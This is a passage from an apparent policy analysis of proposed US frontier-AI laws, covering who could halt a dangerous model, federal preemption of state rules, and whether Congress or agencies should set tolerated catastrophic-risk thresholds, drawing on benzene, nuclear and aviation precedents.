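Congress would hear much more about the Secretary's orders than about the Secretary's refusals to act. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary need not reply. The notices and six-monthly reports to Congress cover only orders that the Secretary issued, renewed or withdrew, so the Secretary would not have to mention referrals that led to no action. One more sentence in the bill could add those referrals to the six-monthly report.

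### The only route, even for the president

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law may be read as allowing such a restriction unless it expressly refers to this section of the bill, and a developer could sue to block a restriction imposed outside the procedure.

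The president would keep a great deal of influence because he can fire the Commerce Secretary. He could press the Secretary to halt a model or to leave one alone, but a halt would require a stated basis, a time limit and a copy for Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War, partly because Congress had considered giving presidents that power and decided not to. A president who ignored an explicit ban would be in a weaker position than Truman, although he could claim that the Constitution gives him some power over national security that Congress can't remove.

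The clause applies only when officials act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a determined administration could avoid it by giving a different reason. Officials could perhaps still use export controls, as they did against Anthropic, by calling their concern an ordinary security matter. They would then have fewer procedures to follow when they claimed a smaller danger. A better clause would cover any federal restriction based on what a frontier model can do, with exceptions for ordinary export and consumer law.

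### A judge, the NSA or a new department

Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge halt a model, but only at the Commerce Department's request. Nobody can dismiss a federal judge for an unpopular ruling, and the company would be able to argue its case before a neutral person. Courts can also act quickly. In ordinary lawsuits, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, that lasts up to 14 days.

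The judge would probably know nothing about AI, though, and would have to weigh the department's experts against the company's better-paid ones. The model would stay in use until the judge ruled. Hasty mistakes would tend to keep safe models off the market under the FRONTIER Act and leave dangerous ones on it under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's preference is unsurprising because it has an interest in avoiding a halt, but it also has recent experience of one with no judge involved.

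Both plans depend on the Commerce Department to start the process, so neither would do much if the administration did not want to act. Congress could let a state attorney general or a licensed verifier make the request to the judge as well.

The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, review models before deployment. The NSA already employs many of the people who can tell whether a model would help a hacker, so it would avoid the recruitment problem that Scherer predicted. It knows much less about pathogens. Its findings would often be classified, making them hard for developers to challenge or voters to learn about. The president can also change its leadership quickly, as Trump did in April 2025 when he dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, without a public explanation.

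Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a Department of AI. The Senate would have to confirm its secretary, so senators could at least question the person in charge, which they could not do under the FRONTIER Act. After *Slaughter*, a department would be only slightly less independent than the commission Ro Khanna proposed, since the president could probably dismiss the leaders of either. A commission would still divide decisions among several people. Congress would also need to keep the department from promoting the industry it regulates, because combining those duties went wrong at the Atomic Energy Commission.

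In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, the newest House plan. It was still an outline when Lau and colleagues reported it on 1 December.

The table compares the five plans in which the decision-maker is clearest. The FINRA row describes an AI body that would work as FINRA does today.

| Plan | Who writes the standards | Who can stop a model | Who can dismiss that person | What a court reviews |
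|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department designs the tests, without a pass mark | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Does not arise | Whether the developer took part |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers write their safety plans; CAISI issues voluntary standards | Mainly nobody; the sanction is a fine | Does not arise; the Commerce Secretary picks CAISI's director | Whether a fine is lawful |
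| FINRA-style body | The body, with a federal agency's approval | The body, subject to that agency's review | The body's board; the agency can remove directors only for misconduct | The agency's decision on appeal |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An under secretary sets minimum rules; verifiers propose methods | The Commerce Secretary | The president | A final order, for lawfulness and adequate reasons |
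| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators assess developers | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Nobody, short of impeachment | The request itself, before any halt |

### The fight over state law

Most of the criticism of the Great American AI Act draft concerned preemption, the power of Congress to override state law. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but left them free to regulate how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO union federation among the critics, and two trade associations for software and technology companies among the supporters. The leaders of House Democrats' commission on AI thought the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

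Safety advocates were divided over the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's view that it did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought its preemption of state laws did more harm than the rest of the draft did good. Bullock's judgement is more useful because it identifies the part that needed changing.

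The sponsors replied that the draft was the start of a conversation, and their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, narrows preemption to disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had criticised the June draft, but in a statement published by Capitol Releases she called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. According to Ripon Advance, Obernolte argued that national rules would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road".

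The narrower version would still displace a good deal of state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay that praises much of the revision, calls it a "bold bet" to displace those laws when the federal version might not survive in court. It also objects that the sponsors dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Members of the public could still report incidents to the under secretary in confidence, but the bill would not protect an employee who did so from being fired. That omission is hard to defend, because the bill depends on officials learning what companies do with models they never release.

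The July wording of the bill would stop states from imposing their own audits and incident reports, which would probably displace much of California's verification scheme. It might still let states order a halt to a dangerous model, the most drastic power that a state has considered and one that California's officials recommended in November. Such an order is not plainly disclosure, auditing or reporting, and the clause making the Commerce Secretary's procedure exclusive covers only federal officials. A developer would argue that a state halt conflicts with the federal system, and a court might agree, but the text does not settle the question.

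State attorneys general who opted in would also receive safety reports and could sue developers for violations, though a federal lawsuit over the same conduct would take priority. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, so several large states might sue even if the Justice Department did not.

### Trahan's revision of 19 November

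On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision replaces the July clause with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but leave more protective ones in force. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

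Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, so the federal limit of 72 hours would prevail. A state that assigned verifiers to companies, as California's officials have considered, would probably have the stronger rule and could keep it. It is harder to judge a state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another, such as one that requires reports within 24 hours but exempts incidents during testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists this question among those the revision leaves open. Unless the full text assigns the decision to the under secretary, judges will make it.

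Technology companies dislike the change because it would let each state add rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one standard for all 50 states and argues that differing rules burden small businesses most. The CCIA estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The figure is almost useless for judging the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models.

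The small-business argument is also weak here, since no small business trains a model with 10^26 operations. The better industry argument is that five different state tests for the same risk would take up engineers' time without making anyone safer. A federal floor would not solve this problem unless the federal rules were good enough that states stopped adding to them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, suggested roughly this on a panel with Schruers in December, when he urged Congress to match the strongest state protections.

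On the same panel, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia attacked a three-year freeze on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia is a Republican, so resistance to preemption does not come only from Democrats. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The preemption clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act has no end date.

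### After the November elections

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. By the end of November the bill's co-author was rewriting it, and the Democrats who had rejected Obernolte's June draft were preparing to take control of the House. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, so its sponsors must reintroduce it and committees must start over. Trahan can then introduce her own version, and Obernolte will be in the minority.

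Voters gave the new majority some reason to act. More than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center earlier in 2026, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. Neither result shows whether voters want AI overseen by a Commerce Secretary or a judge, or by a verifier or a government laboratory.

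House Democrats also have to settle which committee will handle AI bills. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. The choice of committee will affect the bills, because members who oversee commerce and members who oversee the intelligence agencies are likely to choose different regulators. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members, plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

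According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support them. A power to halt models will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. He has promised never to "stifle" AI, but his administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, so he might accept a law that lets his Commerce Secretary do the same. He would be less likely to sign a bill with the clause limiting him to that procedure.

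## Who should set the tolerated level of risk, from the 1980s to 2026

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe in numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, but it doesn't set a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be before a model is too dangerous to release. Congress has left such limits out of safety laws before, and in the 1980s the Supreme Court and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each had to decide how to handle the omission.

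### Benzene and "significant" risk

Benzene is a chemical in fuels and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA had little evidence of harm at or below the old limit. It presumed that no exposure was safe and chose the lowest limit that employers could feasibly meet, which was its general policy for substances that cause cancer.

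The Occupational Safety and Health Act told the Labor Secretary to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible", which gave some support to OSHA's policy of setting exposure limits for carcinogens as low as feasible. But in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four. The leading opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens (1980) in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, required OSHA to show first that workers probably faced a "significant" risk under the old limit. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

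OSHA might have won if it had used the testimony to estimate each worker's risk. An industry witness had testified that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If the same people stayed in the job for 45 years, that would be at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA argued that nobody could calculate the benefit precisely and that it had to choose the most protective limit. It later adopted one death per 1,000 workers over a working life as its guide to what counted as a significant risk, and in 1987 it reissued the one-part limit with estimates of the risk.

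Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, said the 1980 ruling put the burden of scientific uncertainty on workers. A later decision about cottonseed mills partly supports his point. According to a US Department of Justice brief, medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the mill workers, but the Labor Secretary applied the ruling's test and found too little evidence of a significant risk to lower the exposure limits. An AI agency would find the same test harder to meet, because it would have no sick workers to count.

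Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had avoided the choice between workers' lives and industry's money and unlawfully passed it to the Secretary. An early draft of the law protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick asked what employers in Florida were supposed to do about mosquitoes. The senators changed "any" to "material" but kept "feasible", which Rehnquist called "a legislative mirage". In an opinion no other justice joined, he argued for striking the provision down so that elected representatives would have to make "the hard choices".

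A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the US Supreme Court found more meaning in "feasible" than Rehnquist had. It held that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits, because Congress had already done so by putting workers' health first, limited only by what industry could achieve. After the two rulings, OSHA decided which risks were significant, but the statute required it to reduce those risks as far as feasible.

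### The nuclear safety goals

Congress required nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection" but did not define the phrase. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to work out how safe was safe enough. It took public comments, held workshops and tried out draft goals for two years before adopting final ones in 1986. Under these goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to either its neighbours' existing risk of sudden accidental death or their existing risk of dying of cancer.

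At the time, an average American had about a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident. One-thousandth of that, or 1 in 2 million, is the limit for people within about a mile of a plant. Cancer killed about one American in 500 each year, so the limit for people within ten miles is 1 in 500,000. If 100,000 people lived within ten miles, about 200 would die of cancer in a normal year, and the plant would meet the goal if it caused no more than one extra cancer death every five years.

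Many industry commenters wanted 1% instead, which would have allowed ten times the risk. No study of reactors could show which figure was right. The commissioners were unelected, but they published the proposal and heard objections before choosing 0.1%. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy paper, the goals were not a regulation but influenced later decisions, including the analysis of whether older plants had to make improvements.

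The goals would not transfer well to a frontier model, because its risks could reach everyone rather than only people living nearby. A 1-in-2-million yearly risk for each of 340 million Americans comes to 170 expected deaths a year. A model that killed 170 people every year would meet the goal, and so would one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 170,000 people, though most voters would probably fear the second much more. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that regulators in many industries therefore set separate limits for events that kill many people at once.

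### Who sets the limits for AI now

Legislators have mostly regulated AI by computing power. Officials can measure it before a model exists, but it is a poor guide to danger. Developers have chosen capability thresholds, under which a company adds safeguards once a model can do certain things. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that use them. A risk threshold is more direct because it limits how likely a given harm is allowed to be.

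At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds above which severe risks would be "intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capabilities or by estimates of risk, and they have mostly chosen capabilities. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers tend to ask whether a capability could cause a disaster and neglect how likely it is to do so. That can make a threshold too strict when something else would prevent the harm, such as attackers having no access to the model.

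Under established risk management frameworks, an organisation is expected to choose its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often do not fit these frameworks and may even undermine them.

Developers have also done little to find out what the public would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for its process for setting risk tolerance, after finding no evidence that it had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both let developers propose or choose their own limits.

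Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set public risk thresholds. They propose that a regulator or company first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then rely mainly on capability tests, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

The volunteer trial shows how this would work. Suppose intelligence officers believe that ten people a year would seriously try to make a pathogen with a model's help, and that one in 100 of those who mastered the laboratory work would release it. A model that raised the success rate by ten percentage points would then lead, on average, to one extra attack per century. If the government would tolerate only one extra attack per 1,000 years, the pass mark would have to be one percentage point instead of ten.

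The developer knows most about the model and the government knows most about the attackers, so neither can calculate the risk well alone. Someone still has to decide whether the tolerated risk is one event per century or one per millennium.

The unit in which risk is measured matters as much as the numerical limit. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Under the same limit, an AI model used for all 8,760 hours of a year would have to keep its yearly chance of catastrophe below about 1 in 114,000. But a popular model may run as a million copies at once. If officials counted each copy's hours separately, the limit would permit almost nine catastrophes a year.

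Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. A regulator could check the estimates, or require separate assessors for each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor could easily skew the overall estimate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that existing thresholds barely address who may obtain a capability. A ten-point gap is more tolerable if only hospitals and vetted laboratories can use the model.

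### What the FRONTIER Act's definition leaves open

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a model's safeguards are adequate if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A licensed verifier would apply this test to the largest developers, but the developers would still choose the risk thresholds in their own frameworks.

Suppose a new model would bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping to cause a $1 trillion disaster. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives an expected loss of $100 million. The benefits are 50 times larger, so the model passes a cost-benefit test. It would fail a cap that allowed no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of such a disaster. A minor update can fail the cost-benefit test but meet the cap.

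| Model | Benefits | Chance of a $1 trillion loss | Expected loss | Benefits test | Cap of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major new model | $5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Passes | Fails |
| Same model, better safeguards | $5 billion | 1 in 1 million | $1 million | Passes | Passes |
| Minor update | $2 million | 1 in 200,000 | $5 million | Fails | Passes |

The benefits test has a good rationale. Stopping the first model in the table would give up $5 billion in benefits to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, and if those benefits included new medicines, people could die because of the cap. A cap also blocks a very useful model at the same level of danger as a useless one.

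But the benefits test allows a great deal of risk. A model worth $5 billion would pass until its chance of causing the disaster reached 1 in 200. If developers released ten such models, each just inside that limit, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5%, but the test considers one model at a time. It also allows more risk from more valuable models, so a model worth $50 billion could have nearly a 1-in-20 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss and still pass.

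The definition doesn't specify whose benefits count. The $5 billion might go mostly to shareholders and customers, while the trillion-dollar loss would fall on people who had never used the model, and no developer could compensate them. It also doesn't specify what to compare the benefits with. If customers could get 99% of the value from models already on sale, the new one would add only $50 million and fail the test. The bill defines risk more carefully, excluding information that people can already find in similar form outside AI models. A developer therefore could not excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same ones.

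The comparison is even harder when it includes deaths. In 2024 the US Transportation Department valued a life at roughly $13 million when weighing safety rules. At that value, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of $1.3 billion, so the $5 billion model passes. Many people would still reject the model because they fear one enormous disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over centuries. Developers choose which verifier to hire, and the bill doesn't require verifiers to multiply probability by cost. A cautious verifier could treat a catastrophe as 100 times worse than its expected cost and fail the trillion-dollar model too.

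A cap would settle that disagreement, but a verifier would have to tell a 1-in-10,000 chance from a 1-in-100,000 one, which nobody can yet do reliably for AI. Britain's nuclear regulator combines a cap with a balancing test. It considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Congress could add such a cap to the FRONTIER Act and keep the benefits test for models whose risk falls below it.

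### The case for legislators

The main argument for letting legislators choose the limit is that how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement, which expertise does not settle. If officials make that choice and present it as a technical finding, people who disagree on moral grounds may feel they have to argue about statistics instead.

A person who takes a medicine has agreed to its risks, at least in principle, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic or a failed power grid. A vote by elected representatives is the closest a large population can come to consenting to such risks. Legislators also have to weigh the interests of the people who would gain from a model against those of the people it would endanger, whereas a developer bargains only with its customers and investors.

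Legislators can also lose their seats over a limit they voted for. If Congress instead votes for a standard of "unreasonable risk", members can take credit for safety and blame the agency for every model it blocks or allows. Rehnquist made roughly this complaint.

These arguments are strongest for harms that voters can see. A legislator who set the yearly risk limit at 1 in 1,000 when it should have been 1 in 10,000 would probably leave office before anyone noticed the mistake. Most of the people an American model could harm live abroad and can't vote for Congress, so Congress can consent on behalf of only some of those at risk, and an appointed agency has the same limitation.

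### The case for agencies

The first argument for letting an agency set the tolerated level of risk is that numbers written into statutes go out of date. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which in effect set the tolerated risk at zero by banning any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Chemists then learned to detect far smaller traces, so the clause began to cover risks too small to matter. When the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after it caused tumours in rats, Congress stopped the ban. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that regulators could not make an exception for negligible risks from pesticide residues in processed food. Congress replaced the zero limit for pesticides in 1996, 38 years after adopting it. A number in an AI law would probably go out of date much faster.

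Legislators also often can't agree on a number. The senators who drafted the workplace safety law knew that "feasible" was vague, and one said so during the debate, but they passed it. If only legislators may choose the limit, the public may therefore have no legal limit. The only limits would then be the developers' own, set by people the public doesn't elect.

A sensible limit also depends on evidence that accumulates after a law passes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. In the first calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at one plant than at the other, but recalculation cut the difference to a factor of about two. A legislature that had relied on the first estimate could have closed a plant unnecessarily.

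That episode also counts against the agencies, because experts had produced the factor of 13. The same group complains that a backup shutdown system in other plants was much less reliable in practice than on paper. In the benzene case, Chief Justice Warren Burger thought an official who had properly considered the facts should have wide discretion over which risks were significant, according to *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the opinions. An agency deserves that discretion only if it publishes the uncertainty in its risk estimates along with the estimates themselves.

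Voters can also influence an agency's choice of risk limit through the president. Since *Slaughter*, presidents control nearly every regulator, so that choice is more democratic than it was in 1986, though the limit may change with each president.

Each side is right about part of the decision. Congress has the better claim to choose between one extra attack a century and one a millennium, because that choice requires a judgement about values. But it will never have the evidence in time to turn that choice into a pass mark for a particular trial.

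### Mixed designs

Several designs would divide the work between Congress and an agency. They differ most in what happens when Congress fails to act, as it often does.

| Design | Who chooses the limit | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the statute, agency measures | Congress | The limit stays, even if it is out of date |
| Expiry date | Congress or the agency, for a fixed period | The limit lapses, or a default replaces it |
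| Required vote | The agency proposes and Congress approves | The agency's proposal has no effect |
| Citizens' panel | Officials, after hearing the panel | The officials' limit stands |

Congress has put a risk figure in a statute before. Under the Clean Air Act as amended in 1990, the EPA must review its rules for an industry if the most exposed person would still have more than a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer from the industry's pollution. In 2008 a federal appeals court accepted the EPA's view that it must review the rules when the risk exceeds that figure but need not reduce the risk to that level.

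An AI law could use a number in the same way, so that an estimate above 1 in 100,000 would force the agency to examine the model and publish its reasons for allowing it. This would suit current AI risk estimates, which are good enough to prompt a review but too uncertain to decide whether a model should be allowed. A later Congress could make the threshold a binding limit if the estimates improved.

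An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a limit, but who benefits from delay depends on what happens if they don't act. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents only had to wait. If a ten-point AI limit expired after three years with no replacement, companies would have a reason to block a new one, but if it tightened to five points instead, they would have a reason to ask for a vote. Automatic tightening is better for catastrophic risks, although it could hold back harmless models while Congress argued.

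Requiring votes in Congress would put members on the record without asking them to design the test. Since 2011, the House has several times passed the REINS Act, which would require both chambers to approve major rules, but it has not become law. Any such approval would have to pass both chambers and then go to the president, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that one chamber could not veto an agency's decision by itself.

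For AI, Congress could require its own vote only on the tolerated level of risk and let the agency change tests on its own. If every new pass mark needed a vote, the delay would defeat the purpose of having an agency. The first vote would be the riskiest, because if Congress rejected the agency's proposal, there would be no limit unless the statute already set one.

A citizens' panel would involve people who are neither officials nor candidates. In 2017 South Korea's government asked 471 randomly chosen citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. They studied the issue for about a month and heard from both sides. The government followed their advice after 59.5% voted to finish the reactors. A similar panel on AI could learn what a 1-in-10,000 risk means and what people would give up under a stricter limit, which most voters and legislators don't have time to do.

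Nobody can vote a panel out, and whoever selects its briefing papers can influence its answer. With only a few hundred members, it also can't represent every small group that a risk might affect. It should therefore only advise, and the agency or committee that receives its advice should have to publish a reply. If a panel chose a tolerated risk of 1 in a million and officials chose 1 in 10,000, the public could see the difference and ask why.

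### What the public has said

Surveys show wide support for regulating AI, but they provide little evidence of how much risk people would accept. *Frontier AI Regulation*, in a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the FDA does. The poll was taken ten months before ChatGPT's release, and "certain AI systems" might include anything from a diagnostic tool to a frontier model.

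Later polls have asked about the general direction of policy. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center poll of 5,410 American adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of about 3,100 adults, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Both results are evidence that Americans want more caution than they think they are getting. But neither question mentioned a new agency, or what respondents would give up if a regulator blocked a useful model.

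In the best-known early survey of acceptable risk, published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people (members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses) to rate 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power and driving. The participants thought most of these should be safer. They tolerated more risk from activities they considered beneficial, which gives some support to the FRONTIER Act's approach. But their answers also depended on whether a risk was familiar, whether people could control it and whether it could kill many at once, and a simple comparison of expected gains and losses ignores all three. Because the sample was small and came from one town, the survey is better evidence of how people reason about risk than of what most Americans would accept.

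Asking people to put a number on tolerable risk would probably not work well, since respondents often give similar answers about a 1-in-10,000 risk and one ten times smaller. Comparisons are easier to answer, so a pollster could ask whether a frontier model should be as safe as a nuclear plant, a commercial flight or a new medicine, and whether people would wait an extra year for a better model to get that level of safety. The answers would not settle the limit, but they would give legislators something more specific to vote on than "unreasonable risk".
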